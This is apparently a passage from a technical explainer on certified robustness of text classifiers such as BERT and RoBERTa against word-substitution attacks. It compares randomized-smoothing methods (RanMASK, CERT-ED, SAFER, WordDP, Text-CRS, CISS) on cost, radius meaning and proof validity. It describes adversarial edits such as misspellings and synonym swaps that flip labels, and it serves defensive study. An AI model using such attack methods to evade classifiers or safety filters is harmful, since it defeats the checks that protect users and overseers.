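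### What the published certificates cost

Ye and colleagues certified 1,250 film reviews and 6,500 Amazon product reviews using 5,000 copies of each, or nearly 39 million classifications in total. Zeng and colleagues used 6,000 copies per text, counting both samples.

*CERT-ED* gives the most useful timings, because Huang and colleagues ran their deletion method and RanMASK on the same hardware (one Nvidia A100, a data-center GPU) with the same base model, RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Both methods hid 90% of the words and used 1,000 copies to predict and 4,000 to certify:

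| Test set | Average words | RanMASK, seconds per text | CERT-ED, seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG-News (news topics) | 38 | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 231 | 13.3 | 3.3 |
| Spam-assassin (email) | 228 | 13.9 | 3.3 |
| LUN (unreliable news) | 270 | 14.6 | 4.8 |
| SatNews (satirical news) | 385 | 17.8 | 5.8 |

Deletion was about three times faster than masking on average because it shortens the input. A 231-word review with 90% of its words deleted leaves the network about 23 words to process, while a masked copy still has 231 positions. The AG-News texts are short, so deletion saves less time on them and was only 1.7 times faster.

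Huang and colleagues put the total for certification at about 250 GPU-hours. Multiplying the time per text by the size of each test set gives about 172 hours for RanMASK and 50 for CERT-ED, so the total evidently covers both methods. Training took another 70 hours or so. These are small amounts of computing for a research group, and a developer who only wants to know how robust a classifier is has to do this work once.

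### The cost of every prediction

A deployed smoothed classifier has to take a new vote for every text it labels, even when nobody needs a radius, whereas an ordinary classifier runs once per text. Based on the IMDB timings, a vote of 1,000 copies would take about 0.7 seconds with deletion and 2.7 seconds with masking. Labeling a million such reviews a day would occupy about 8 A100s with deletion, or 31 with masking.

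The obvious way to reduce computation is to use fewer copies in each vote. Zeng and colleagues and Huang and colleagues both cut the vote to 100 copies when they tested their classifiers against attack programs. Even so, the attack experiments in *CERT-ED* used about 200 days of A100 time, nearly twenty times as much as certification, because an attack program queries the classifier repeatedly and each query requires a vote.

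A certificate is also less reliable in practice when the deployed classifier votes over fewer copies. The majority it guarantees can be slim, like the 0.55 left to the ten-word review after one edit. If an attacker pushes the share that low, a vote of 100 copies is wrong about 16% of the time, while a vote of 1,000 is wrong less than 0.1% of the time. A defender who certifies with thousands of copies but deploys with a hundred has a valid proof about a slightly different classifier from the one in use.

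### Reusing samples and stopping early

Zeng and colleagues use one set of counts for every radius they try, because the vote share is measured on the original text and does not depend on what the attacker does. They need no correction for trying many radii, since all of them follow from the same lower bound and are valid if that bound is. The same counts also work for other kinds of attacker, such as one who can only insert words. Changing the masking rate, however, changes the smoothing distribution, so the defender has to draw new copies. Anyone who tries several rates on a text and reports the best radius also has to divide α among the rates.

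With a fixed budget, most of the copies drawn for an easy text are unnecessary. By Voráček's calculation, 1,000 copies are enough to tell a true share of 0.5 from a threshold of 0.4 with an error probability of about 2 in a billion. The first few dozen copies may make it clear that a text will pass or fail. If 5,000 copies are too few for a hard text, the defender cannot simply draw more and test again, because the first test has used up the whole error allowance and every further test adds another chance of a false certificate.

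Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021) avoid this problem in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* by planning the tests in advance. The defender fixes a target radius and a number of stages. Each stage draws a new sample, much larger than the one before, after which the defender certifies the radius, gives up, or continues. With s stages, each test has an error allowance of only α/s.

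Voráček uses *confidence sequences*, which give a new interval after every copy and keep the chance that any of them is ever wrong below α. The defender can therefore stop sampling as soon as the answer is clear. One version recalculates the interval only when the number of copies reaches 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and allows the k-th interval an error probability of at most α/(k(k + 1)). These probabilities never add up to more than α, however long the sampling goes on.

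In the other version, an imaginary gambler bets on the label of each copy. To test whether the vote share could be 0.60, the gambler bets at odds that would be fair if it were. At fair odds, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most 1 in 20, so if that happens, the defender can reject 0.60 at 95% confidence. The method runs this test for every possible vote share at once, and the interval consists of the shares not yet rejected.

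On CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, Voráček measured how many copies each method needed to decide whether an image could be certified at a given radius. At a radius of 0.5, betting needed 531 copies on average, the doubling version 635, and the staged method of Horváth and colleagues 1,976. At a radius of 2, betting needed 2,130 and the staged method 4,623.

These are image results, but the statistics work the same way for words, since each copy either gets the label or does not. At a masking rate of 90%, the threshold for one edit is 0.60. A gambler who already knew the true share of copies that get the label would need only about 10 copies on average if it were 0.95, and about 3,600 if it were 0.62. A real method has to estimate the share as it goes and needs somewhat more. The number of copies saved therefore depends on how many texts have shares close to the threshold, and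 an operator who wants the largest radius for each text will save fewer than one who only needs to know whether a fixed radius holds.

More radical proposals try to avoid most of the sampling. *RRISE* (2026) reviews several, including methods that reuse certification results across related classifiers, and still describes sampling for every input as an obstacle when answers must be fast. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) replaces much of the sampling with a formula that treats the network as approximately linear around the input, and reports nearly ten times faster certification on images. This approximation is natural for noise added to pixels, but it has no obvious equivalent for text that has lost nine words in ten.

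## What does a certified radius of three words promise?

Suppose a 38-word news item, about the average length in the AG-News test set, has a certified radius of 3 in Hamming distance. An attacker can choose three of its 38 positions in 8,436 ways. If the vocabulary has 50,265 entries, as RoBERTa's does, the attacker can put any of 50,264 other words in each chosen position. That makes about 1.07 × 10^18 texts with three changes, and the smoothed classifier gives every one of them the same label as the original. The label stays the same even if the attacker replaces the three most important words and turns the sentence into gibberish.

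The radius does not show that the label is right, since a classifier can give the same wrong label to a text and all its neighbours. It also does not show whether a fourth change would alter the label.

### When an edit changes the right answer

Some edits within the radius make the original label wrong. In the earlier masking example, the review "The plot is thin but the actors are a joy" had a certified radius of 1, so the certificate also guarantees a positive label for "The plot is thin but the actors are a bore". If the attacker may insert words, one edit turns "This is a good film" into "This is not a good film".

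In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) rewrote real film reviews with small changes that reverse the sentiment. In one negative example of 35 words, the reviewer was "extremely tolerant" and felt "quite sick by the end". Replacing "tolerant" with "amused" and "sick" with "happy" made the review positive. The two versions are at Hamming distance 2, so a classifier that labels the original negative with a certified radius of 2 must also label the rewritten version negative, which is wrong.

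This limits every classifier, however good. Suppose a classifier correctly gives different labels to two texts that are d edits apart. Their radii can add up to at most d − 1, because otherwise some text between them would lie within both radii and the classifier would have to give it both labels. For the two versions of this review, d is 2, so at least one of them must have a radius of 0. On a test set made up of such pairs, even a perfect classifier would have a certified accuracy of zero against two edits.

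Zeng and colleagues write that human judges should decide whether an altered text keeps its label, and that the text is not adversarial if the judges choose another label or cannot decide. But the procedure that calculates their radius only counts changed words. The proof therefore also covers texts that their definition excludes, including some on which the classifier should change its answer.

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) call an altered text *fickle* if the classifier changes its answer when it shouldn't, and *obstinate* if the classifier keeps its answer when it should change. A certificate rules out only the first kind of mistake. The number of edits doesn't determine whether the meaning changes. "I truly enjoy this film" is at Hamming distance 4 from "I really like the movie" and means nearly the same, while "I hardly like the movie" is at distance 1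 and means the opposite. A radius large enough to include the first rewording therefore also includes the second.

Chen, Ji and Evans tested whether training a classifier to keep its answer when a word is replaced by a synonym also makes it more likely to keep its answer when the meaning changes. The task was to decide whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. Training BERT with SAFER's random synonym swaps cut the success rate of synonym attacks from 36.6% to 10.6%. A second attack replaced a single word with its antonym and succeeded if the classifier's answer stayed the same. After SAFER's training, this attack's success rate rose from 57.5% to 63.3% with BERT and from 55.9% to 67.2% with RoBERTa. Some antonym swaps leave the correct answer unchanged, so these rates overstate the errors both before and after training. When the researchers trained BERT on both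 synonyms and antonyms, the best version brought the antonym attack's success rate down to 34.3%, but synonym attacks then succeeded 25.7% of the time. The experiment measured the effect of SAFER's training and did not compute certificates.

### How many edits change a reader's mind?

The closest evidence comes from studies in which people rewrote texts to reverse their labels. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (2019), Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton asked crowd workers to do this to IMDB reviews without unnecessary changes, then checked the results by hand and rejected about 2%. Some individual changes were tiny. One worker inserted "predictable" before "landscape", and another changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating from 3 stars to 8.

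Most complete rewrites were much larger. In *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) measured 76 of the expert rewrites by Gardner and colleagues. The edit distance averaged 14.9% of the review's length, or about 30 edits for a 200-word review. By comparison, the median certified radius on IMDB in *CERT-ED* is 2, for reviews that average 231 words.

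These rewrites show that a certain number of edits can reverse a label, but not that fewer would fail. The editors had to keep the review coherent, and nobody asked them to find the shortest reversal. There were evidently many ways to reverse a review. When two workers rewrote the same one for Kaushik and colleagues, both changed only 25.5% of the positions that at least one of them changed. The figure was 41.6% for the shortest reviews and 16.2% for the longest. An attacker who may insert three words could end a glowing review of any length with "Kidding, it's terrible", and many readers would no longer call it positive. A radius of 2 therefore probably covers few natural reversals of a long review but can easily cover one of a short review.

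Topic labels usually depend on more words. A football report mentions teams, players and scores, so it is still about sport after three words have changed. In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues make a similar distinction between sentiment, which can rest on a single adjective, and fake news, which a classifier has to recognize from features spread across the text. Their results fit this pattern. The IMDB reviews and the Spam-assassin emails have almost the same average length, but with 90% of the words deleted, the median radius was 2 for the reviews and 6 for the emails.

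Ross and colleagues found a similar difference with an automatic editor that searches for small changes that flip a classifier's prediction. On average, it had to change 17.3% of the words to flip a sentiment label and 26.1% to flip a newsgroup topic. The comparison is only suggestive, because these figures measure changes in a model's predictions rather than in human judgments, and the topic task had six labels while the sentiment task had two.

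Even a spam label can depend on one word, since a phishing email may copy a bank's genuine notice and change only the link. If the classifier correctly flags the phishing email and certifies that label against one substitution, it must flag the genuine notice too.

### Three words, three synonyms or every word

A radius means little until the attacker's permitted replacements are known. Suppose that every word in the 38-word news item has ten listed synonyms. Three certificates that might each appear in a paper as a guarantee against word substitution cover very different sets:

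| What the attacker may do | Texts covered | Covers "good" → "bad"? | Covers four synonym swaps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace up to three words with anything in the vocabulary | 1.07 × 10^18 | Yes | No |
| Replace up to three words with listed synonyms | 8.5 × 10^6 | No | No |
| Replace every word with a listed synonym | 3.7 × 10^39 | No | Yes |

A certificate for replacing any three words also covers replacing three words with synonyms, whatever synonym list the attacker uses. But it neither implies nor follows from a certificate for synonym swaps at every position, which covers far more texts but doesn't apply if even one replacement is missing from the list.

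Restricting replacements to synonyms avoids most reversals of meaning if the synonym list is good. But words that are synonyms in one sentence may not be in another. In an example from Chen, Ji and Evans, replacing "race" with "competition" in "the whole race of human kind" changes what the phrase describes. A defender who includes such pairs in the list to cover more attackers also certifies more edits that change the meaning.

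### What counts as one edit?

In *CERT-ED*, Huang and colleagues count edits in tokens, which are defined by how the attacker splits the text. In their experiments, tokens are separated by spaces. RoBERTa splits text into *subword tokens* (words or pieces of words), but the certificate does not count edits in those.

A misspelling counts as one word edit. One attack shown by Zeng and colleagues changes "football" to "fo0tba1l", which is one edit in words and two in characters. In subword tokens, the count depends on how the model splits the misspelling. If "football" is one token and "fo0tba1l" becomes five, the attacker has made one substitution and four insertions. A radius of 3 in words covers any misspelling of any three words, including strings that appear in no dictionary.

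A radius in subword tokens is harder to translate into words. An attacker can replace a word with a long string that the model splits into dozens of tokens, so no fixed number of token edits covers every replacement of a single word.

Word certificates can miss small character edits. Removing the space from "very good" gives "verygood", a change of one character. If words are split at white space, this takes two word edits, a substitution and a deletion. A Hamming certificate doesn't cover it because it changes the number of words. A defender worried about such attacks can delete random characters instead of random words and get a radius in characters. Even then, a small edit can change the correct label, since one character separates "The food is now good" from "The food is not good".

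Some other measures of how easily a label changes depend less on the size of the unit. *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* (2021) uses *block sensitivity*, which allows changes to whole groups of words, because rewriting a phrase may change the meaning when no single-word edit can. Splitting the text into smaller units never lowers this measure. A certified radius lacks this consistency, so a radius of 3 may be a much weaker guarantee in one paper than in another.

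### Medians, rates and curves

Papers usually summarize the radii of a test set in a few numbers. The *median certified radius* is the largest number of edits against which at least half of the test texts are correctly labelled and certified. Wrongly labelled texts count as failures. Zeng and colleagues give an example of five texts, where two are misclassified and the others have radii of 1, 2 and 3, so the median is 1. Leaving out the two errors would raise the median to 2, which means a classifier could score higher by misclassifying hard texts.

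In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues give misclassified texts a radius of 0. In the example, this leaves the median unchanged and makes the mean 1.2, whereas the three correctly classified texts alone average 2. But a zero can mean either that the label was wrong or that it was right and the defender could not certify even one edit.

A useless classifier can also have the same median radius as an accurate one. In *CERT-ED*, RanMASK had a median radius of 2 on the IMDB reviews with either 90% or 95% of the words masked, but its accuracy was 86.9% at 90% and exactly 50% at 95%. At 95%, the classifier probably gave every review the same label. It would then be right half of the time, because half of the reviews are positive, and its unanimous votes would produce large radii. With an even number of texts, the median lies midway between the two middle values. Here those would be the 0 of a misclassified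 review and the smallest radius among the correctly classified reviews. A median of 2 fits if that smallest radius was 4, the largest possible for a four-word review.

The *certified rate* is the radius divided by the number of words in the text. A radius of 3 is a rate of 15% for a 20-word text and 1% for a 300-word text. The rate helps compare texts of different lengths, but it favours short ones. At a fixed masking rate of 90%, no text can have a radius above 6 under majority voting, unless it is so short that few or no words stay visible. The highest possible certified rate is therefore about 16% for a 38-word news item and 1.6% for a 385-word article. Even at a high certified rate, the certificate can require the wrong label, because a single "not" can reverse the meaning of a text of any length.

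A curve of certified accuracy against radius is more informative than the median radius, which is only the largest radius at which the curve is still at 50% or above. Suppose one classifier certifies 95% of texts against two edits and none against three, while another certifies 55% against two and 45% against three to ten. Both have a median of 2, but the first certifies far more texts against an attacker limited to two edits and offers no guarantee against one who can make three.

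### Counting the texts in a certificate

A radius in Hamming distance and a radius in edit distance use different units, so one cannot rank them by the number alone. Huang and colleagues introduced the *certified cardinality* in *CERT-ED* to compare them. It is the number of distinct texts that a certificate covers, usually given as a base-10 logarithm. For a Hamming radius r, a text of n words and a vocabulary of V words, it is

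Σ C(n, i) × (V − 1)^i, summed from i = 0 to r.

For two substitutions in a 38-word text, the largest term is C(38, 2) × 50,264² = 703 × 50,264², or about 1.78 × 10^12, which has a base-10 logarithm of 12.25. Texts with only one changed word add 1.9 million. Huang and colleagues report the same value, 12.25, as the median for RanMASK on AG-News, where the median radius is 2.

An edit-distance certificate with the same radius covers all these texts and many more. In a 38-word text without repeated words, two insertions produce about 1.97 × 10^12 texts, and one insertion plus one substitution produces about 3.65 × 10^12. Deletions add few, because the attacker has no new word to choose. The total is about 7.4 × 10^12, roughly four times the number for substitutions alone. The exact count takes a lot of computation for real texts, so Huang and colleagues use a lower bound that is typically about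 a tenth of the exact count. On AG-News, the median logarithm of this bound is 12.65 for their deletion method, again with a median radius of 2.

A certificate that covers fewer texts can be more useful. For the 38-word text, a Hamming certificate for three substitutions covers about 10^18 texts, while an edit-distance certificate for two edits covers fewer than 10^13. But only the edit-distance certificate still applies if the attacker inserts a word.

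Nearly all the texts counted are also implausible as attacks. If each word has ten synonyms, only 70,300 of the 1.78 × 10^12 two-word substitutions use synonyms at both positions, or about one in 25 million. The total also depends heavily on the assumed vocabulary. With 500,000 words instead of 50,265, the same masking certificate would cover about a hundred times as many texts, with no change to the proof or the classifier. The figure of 50,265 is a convention, since it is the size of RoBERTa's subword vocabulary, while the attacker edits words separated by white space.

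Differences in cardinality look larger than the differences in radius that produce them. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues report median cardinalities up to 30 orders of magnitude larger than those of earlier methods. For a 228-word email, counting only substitutions, an increase of that size corresponds to raising the radius from 6 edits to 11.

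## Can random synonyms protect against chosen synonyms?

If an attacker may replace any of the words in a 38-word news item with one of ten listed synonyms, a certificate has to cover 3.7 × 10^39 texts. SAFER can provide such a certificate because the defender knows which synonyms the attacker may use and builds the random copies from them. Masking cannot, because its overlap falls below one half after a few words change.

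### Two lists for each word

Ye and colleagues derive both the attacker's synonym sets and the defender's perturbation sets from GloVe, a public collection of word vectors in which words used in similar contexts lie close together. Antonyms such as "good" and "bad" are also used in similar contexts, so the researchers first adjust the vectors to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. They then treat two words as synonyms if their vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.8, where 1 means the vectors point the same way and 0 means they are at right angles.

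Under this definition, two words that share a synonym may not be synonyms of each other. For example, "good" may be a synonym of "great", and "great" of "superb", while the similarity between "good" and "superb" is just below 0.8. SAFER therefore groups all words connected by a chain of synonyms. A word's perturbation set consists of the K words in its group that are closest to it, including the word itself, or the whole group if it has fewer than K words. The default is K = 100.

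To make a random copy, SAFER independently replaces each word with a member of its perturbation set, chosen uniformly at random. The set includes the original word, so a word whose set has 100 members stays the same in only 1% of copies. A word without synonyms is the only member of its set and never changes.

Suppose the attacker replaces a word with one of its synonyms. The overlap at that position is the share of the original word's perturbation set that also belongs to the synonym's perturbation set. SAFER calculates this share for every synonym the attacker could choose and keeps the smallest, written q. Because SAFER replaces each word independently, the overlaps at different positions multiply. An attacker who may change R words does the most damage at the R positions with the smallest values of q, and can shift any label's vote share by at most

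1 − q₁ × q₂ × … × q_R,

where q₁ to q_R are those R values. By the margin condition, SAFER certifies the text if the gap between the top two vote shares is more than twice this amount. Ye and colleagues set R to the length of the text, which leaves every word open to attack.

Words in the same group have perturbation sets of equal size. Any copy that both texts can produce is therefore equally likely from either one, and the overlap bound is the best possible.

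### A three-word example

Take the text "Truly good film", with K = 5 and these invented lists:

| Word | Perturbation set | Attacker's synonym | Synonym's perturbation set | q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| truly | truly, really, genuinely | really | truly, really, genuinely | 1 |
| good | good, great, fine, nice, decent | great | great, good, fine, nice, excellent | 0.8 |
| film | film, movie, picture, flick, feature | movie | movie, film, picture, flick, show | 0.8 |

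The original has 3 × 5 × 5 = 75 possible copies, and so does the attacked text "Really great movie". The two texts share 3 × 4 × 4 = 48 copies, so the overlap is 48/75 = 0.64, which is also the product of the three values of q. The attack can shift 0.36 of the vote, so the winning label needs a lead of more than 0.72. With two labels, it needs a vote share above 0.86.

With only 75 copies, the defender can label them all. If 65 are positive, the worst attack replaces 27 of them with negative copies and leaves 38 positive, a majority by one vote. If only 64 are positive, the same attack could leave 37, and the certificate fails. Against an attacker who may change only one word, a vote share above 0.70 is enough for a certificate.

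### Why every word can be open to attack

"Truly", "really" and "genuinely" form a group with fewer than K words, so all three have the same perturbation set. The random copies contain the same mixture of the three at that position whichever one the text uses, so swapping one for another has no effect on the vote. If every word in a text belonged to such a small group, the original and the attacked text would have identical smoothing distributions, and even a slim majority would certify every combination of swaps.

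Words from larger groups do reduce the overlap. If each has q = 0.9, a text can contain at most six such words, because 0.9^7 is less than one half. If q is 0.95, the limit is 13. Masking at rates of 90% and 95% has the same limits, but in SAFER only words from larger groups count towards them.

Long reviews can pass only if such words are rare or have q very close to 1. SAFER's allowance for sampling error raises the required overlap to 0.523. Film reviews in the IMDB set average more than 200 words, and SAFER certified 81.16% of the test reviews with a convolutional network, a fairly small model that scans short runs of words. The product of q over all the words in each certified review must have exceeded 0.523. For a 200-word review, that requires an average q of about 0.997.

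SAFER needs only the base classifier's labels, so Ye and colleagues could use it with larger models too. They trained the base classifiers on randomly altered texts to prepare them for SAFER's altered copies. Certified accuracy on IMDB rose to 82.03% with a network that reads individual characters and to 87.35% with BERT. On Amazon reviews with five possible labels, however, it was only 24.92% with the convolutional network. A classifier that gave every review the same label would reach 20% if the five labels were equally common.

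### How long should the lists be?

Ye and colleagues varied K on IMDB with the convolutional network:

| K | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% | 22.89 |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% | 11.16 |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% | 6.93 |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% | 4.85 |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% | 2.41 |

With K = 20, more groups are too large to fit into a perturbation set, so swaps inside them reduce the overlap, and the certificate fails for about a quarter of the reviews that the classifier labels correctly. With K = 1,000, nearly every correct label is certified, but the replacements are so far from the original words that the classifier gets a third of the reviews wrong. Certified accuracy is highest at K = 100, where the longer lists barely reduce clean accuracy.

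Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention*, object that the synonym groups connect many words with unrelated meanings through chains of synonyms. In their experiments, SAFER's clean accuracy fell from 96% to 82% as they increased the noise to gain robustness. They used the synonym table of Jia and colleagues, which they describe as more complicated than SAFER's own. With that table, SAFER certified 69.20% of IMDB reviews with BERT, compared with 87.35% in the original SAFER paper. The two tests also used different samples of reviews and different error rates, but the table probably explains most of the difference.

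### WordDP and differential privacy

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Robustness to Word Substitution Attack with Differential Privacy*, limit the attacker to L synonym swaps. Differential privacy is a standard for protecting individual records in a database. A randomized calculation meets it at level ε if changing one record multiplies the probability of any result by at most e^ε. Their method, WordDP, treats a sentence as the database and its words as the records, and requires the same limit to hold for up to L swaps together. The winning label's average score can then shrink by a factor of at most e^ε, and a rival's can grow by the same factor. The label is safe if

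winning score > e^(2ε) × highest rival score.

With two labels, the winning score has to exceed 0.73 at ε = 0.5, 0.88 at ε = 1 and 0.95 at ε = 1.5. On IMDB, the share of reviews that passed this test approached zero at about ε = 1.5.

The random copies are texts within L swaps of the input. WordDP draws them uniformly and weights their scores afterwards, so n copies need n + 1 classifications. Drawing copies with exactly the right probabilities would require the defender to classify every possible copy first. Copies whose scores are close to the input's get more weight, but at ε = 1 the largest weight is less than twice the smallest.

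Wang and colleagues report 6.25 seconds per IMDB review, compared with 230 for SAFER. They attribute SAFER's slowness to calculating overlaps between lists. But q depends only on the word and the table, so a defender could calculate it once for the whole vocabulary and look it up afterwards.

WordDP's certificate applies to discrete words rather than vectors, but its proof has a gap when L is smaller than the number of words that have synonyms. The proof uses the same set of possible copies for the original and the attacked text, but in practice the classifier receives only the attacked text and must draw copies around it. Suppose a text has ten words with one synonym each, and L is 2. The original and an attacked version with two swaps each have 56 possible copies, but they share only 20. If a base classifier labels the original's 56 copies positive and all other texts negative, the original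 gets a perfect positive score and passes the test at any ε. But 36 of the attacked text's 56 copies are labeled negative, and at ε = 0.5 the weighting is too weak to restore a positive majority.

The gap closes if the swap limit L covers every word, because Wang and colleagues assume that all members of a synonym set have the same synonyms. But their experiments include limits of 20 and 40 swaps on IMDB reviews, which usually have many more words than that.

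The experimental results also cast doubt on WordDP's certificates. Wang and colleagues measured WordDP's accuracy on certified texts after attacks within the L-swap limit. Its accuracy on unattacked texts was close to 100%, so it should have stayed close to 100% if the certificates were valid. The highest accuracies after an attack were 97.2% on IMDB and 71.9% on AG News. The attack program took its synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database, so some of them may have been missing from WordDP's table. If none were missing, roughly a quarter of the certified news items received a wrong label after an attack that, according to their certificates, could not change the label.

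### Making closer synonyms likelier

SAFER replaces "good" with "admirable" as often as with "excellent", provided both are in its perturbation set. Zhang and colleagues consider this unrealistic because "excellent" is closer to "good". For synonym swaps, Text-CRS therefore uses a *staircase distribution*, which ranks a word's synonyms by cosine similarity, starting with the word itself at rank 0, and divides the probability by e^ε at each further rank. They set ε to 5 divided by the length of the list. With 50 synonyms, ε is 0.1, and the synonym at rank 40 is about 2% as likely as the word itself.

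The certified radius is a sum of ranks, not a number of words. If the winning label has vote share p_A and the runner-up p_B, the certificate covers every attack whose replacement ranks add up to at most the larger of

ln(p_A/p_B) / (2ε) and −ln(1 − p_A + p_B) / ε.

With ε = 0.1 and vote shares of 0.95 and 0.05, the radius is 23. The prediction is guaranteed to stay the same if an attacker replaces 23 words with their closest synonyms, or one word with its 23rd-closest. The radius would have to be 200 for the guarantee to hold when an attacker can replace every word of a 50-word text with any of its four closest synonyms.

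This radius refers to actual words, but the proof questionably treats all synonyms as points on one line, so that replacing a word only shifts the staircase along it. Real words each have their own synonym list, in its own order. Suppose "excellent" is at rank 1 for "good", and "decent" is at rank 2 for "good" but rank 40 for "excellent". Under the proof's assumption, replacing "good" with "excellent" changes the probability of drawing "decent" by a factor of at most e^0.1, or about 1.1, but the probability actually falls by a factor of about 45. The formula is therefore not a valid guarantee for an ordinary synonym table, whereas SAFER compares the two words' actual lists.

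### Adding noise to an encoded text

Zhao and colleagues use continuous Gaussian noise to certify predictions against discrete word swaps. Their method, CISS (Causal Intervention by Semantic Smoothing), first encodes the text as a vector using a small network. The defender makes many noisy copies of this vector, a second small network converts each copy into an input for BERT, and BERT labels it. Interval bound propagation gives an upper limit on how far the attacker's synonyms could move the original vector. If that limit is within the radius certified by the Gaussian smoothing, no permitted combination of swaps can change the label.

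Suppose the vector's i-th number is s_i, and the attacker's swaps can move it no lower than l_i and no higher than u_i. The vector can then move at most

D = √(Σ max(u_i − s_i, s_i − l_i)²),

and CISS certifies the text if D ≤ σ × Φ⁻¹(p), where p is the lower bound on the winning label's vote share. With σ = 1 and p = 0.90, D may be up to 1.28. The limit for a unanimous vote over the 30,000 copies that Zhao and colleagues used is about 3.5.

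CISS applies interval bounds only to the small encoder because the bounds can loosen exponentially as a network gets deeper. Training penalizes the encoder if D approaches or exceeds the Gaussian radius, so the encoder learns to keep texts with swapped synonyms close together relative to the noise. The defender therefore hardly needs to tune σ. On Yelp business reviews, certified accuracy stayed between 90.14% and 90.47% as σ went from 0.5 to 4. However, CISS requires the defender to train the encoder and classifier together, while SAFER can use any classifier that returns labels.

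CISS gives a yes-or-no certificate that covers every text the synonym table permits, with all words open to attack. Zhang and colleagues object that it provides a radius only in vector space. It does not give a radius in words, but the vector distance is only a step in proving the certificate.

The method's name comes from a causal argument. Professional reviewers may use more jargon and give harsher reviews, so a classifier can learn to associate jargon with negative reviews. An attacker can then add jargon to a positive review and get it labelled negative. Zhao and colleagues interpret the noise as an intervention that breaks this association. The certificate depends only on D and the vote share, so it is valid with or without this interpretation.

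Using the same synonym table, CISS certified 90.58% of Yelp reviews and SAFER certified 80.63%. On IMDB, CISS certified 76.45% and SAFER 69.20%. CISS still certified 75.25% of IMDB reviews with 300 copies instead of 30,000 and a permitted error rate of 5% instead of 0.1%.

### The same method, different results

These are the published certified accuracies for synonym swaps on IMDB with BERT:

| Test | SAFER | CISS | Staircase |
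|---|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 87.35% | – | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | 69.20% | 76.45% | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, low noise (50 synonyms) | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, medium noise (100 synonyms) | 82.8% | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues, high noise (250 synonyms) | 75.8% | 84.0% | 78.8% |

SAFER's results differ by 18 points between papers, and CISS beats it clearly in two comparisons but loses slightly in the other two. Zhang and colleagues write that their method is more accurate than SAFER and CISS in all settings, but CISS leads it by 5.2 points in the last row. SAFER also leads it, 82.8% to 82.6%, in their low-noise test on Amazon reviews with an LSTM, an older type of network that reads text word by word.

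The word "certified" may not mean the same thing in every row. The procedure in Text-CRS returns a radius, however small, whenever the lower bound on the winning label's vote share exceeds one half. With 50 synonyms and vote shares of 0.52 and 0.48, the staircase radius is 0.41, which is too small to cover one swap. If the comparison counts such texts as certified, longer lists can only lower the score, because they make the copies harder to classify and the score ignores the larger attacks they cover. SAFER's results in that comparison do fall steadily from 50 synonyms to 250, whereas Ye and colleagues, who required protection against swaps of every word, found an improvement from 50 to 100.

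### A word outside the table

None of these guarantees hold if the attacker uses a word missing from the synonym table. For example, if the attacker changes "good" to "goood", SAFER has no synonyms for the misspelling, so every copy of the attacked text contains "goood" and no copy of the original does. The overlap is zero after one edit, and the bound gives no guarantee for the attacked text.

This also limits what we can conclude from certified accuracy about real attacks. Ye and colleagues infer from SAFER's certified accuracy of 87.35% that its accuracy under TextFooler must be at least as high. That follows only if TextFooler's replacements come from SAFER's table, but the published program uses its own rules to select them.

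For future work, Ye and colleagues suggest adding an "OOV" (out-of-vocabulary) token, which replaces any word the classifier does not know, to every word's synonym set. They call the idea naive and expect that better procedures exist. The token could cover an unknown word such as "goood", but not a known word outside the synonym set, such as "gravel".

The placeholder would also undo much of SAFER's advantage. As a synonym of every word, it would connect the whole vocabulary into one group, eliminating the small groups in which swaps don't weaken the guarantee. To certify even one swap to the placeholder, the defender would need more than half of every word's perturbation set to overlap with the placeholder's. The same short list would then supply more than half of the replacements for every word, and those replacements would give the base classifier almost no information about the original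 text. A defender who has to lose that much information can hide the words instead, without a synonym table.

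## What does masking guarantee when the attacker may use any word?

In RanMASK, Zeng and colleagues replace words with a mask symbol instead of synonyms, so the certificate can cover misspellings such as "goood", which SAFER's cannot. Each masked copy of a text shows the same number of words, at random positions. At a masking rate of 90%, four words of a 43-word news item stay visible.

The base classifier is RoBERTa or BERT. Pretraining for both models included predicting masked words, so they have already been trained on text containing the mask symbol. Zeng and colleagues then train them further on texts masked at the same rate as the copies used in the vote.

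### Counting the copies an attacker can reach

One of the paper's examples is the nine-word sentence "Season grades for every college football team this fall". The attacker changes "grades" to "scores" and "football" to "fo0tba1l". If each copy keeps two words, there are 36 possible pairs of visible positions. Of these, 21 avoid both changed words, 14 include exactly one, and one includes both.

The attack can change the label of only the 15 copies that show a changed word. The share of such copies is one minus the overlap. For a text of h words with k visible and d changed, it is

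Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k).

where C(h, k) is again the number of ways to choose k words from h. Here Δ is 15/36, or 0.42, so this sentence needs a vote share above 0.92 for a certificate against two changes.

Δ does not depend on what the attacker writes, so the same certificate covers synonyms from a list, replacements from a language model and misspellings, as long as the number of words stays the same.

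Zeng and colleagues explain their method more optimistically. They expect that few copies will show all the changed words, and that a copy showing only some of them will often still get the right label. In the example, only one of the 36 copies shows both changes. This may help against real attack programs, but it can't be used in the proof, which must count the 14 copies that show one changed word as misclassified too.

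In some attack tests, Zeng and colleagues used a language model to mask improbable words more often, because an attacker is more likely to have written them. The certificate does not apply to this version because its formula assumes that every set of visible positions is equally likely. Changing one word can also alter the language model's probabilities for the other words.

### The published trade-off

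Zeng and colleagues certified 1,000 texts each from AG News and SST-2, a set of sentences from film reviews labelled positive or negative. These are their results with RoBERTa:

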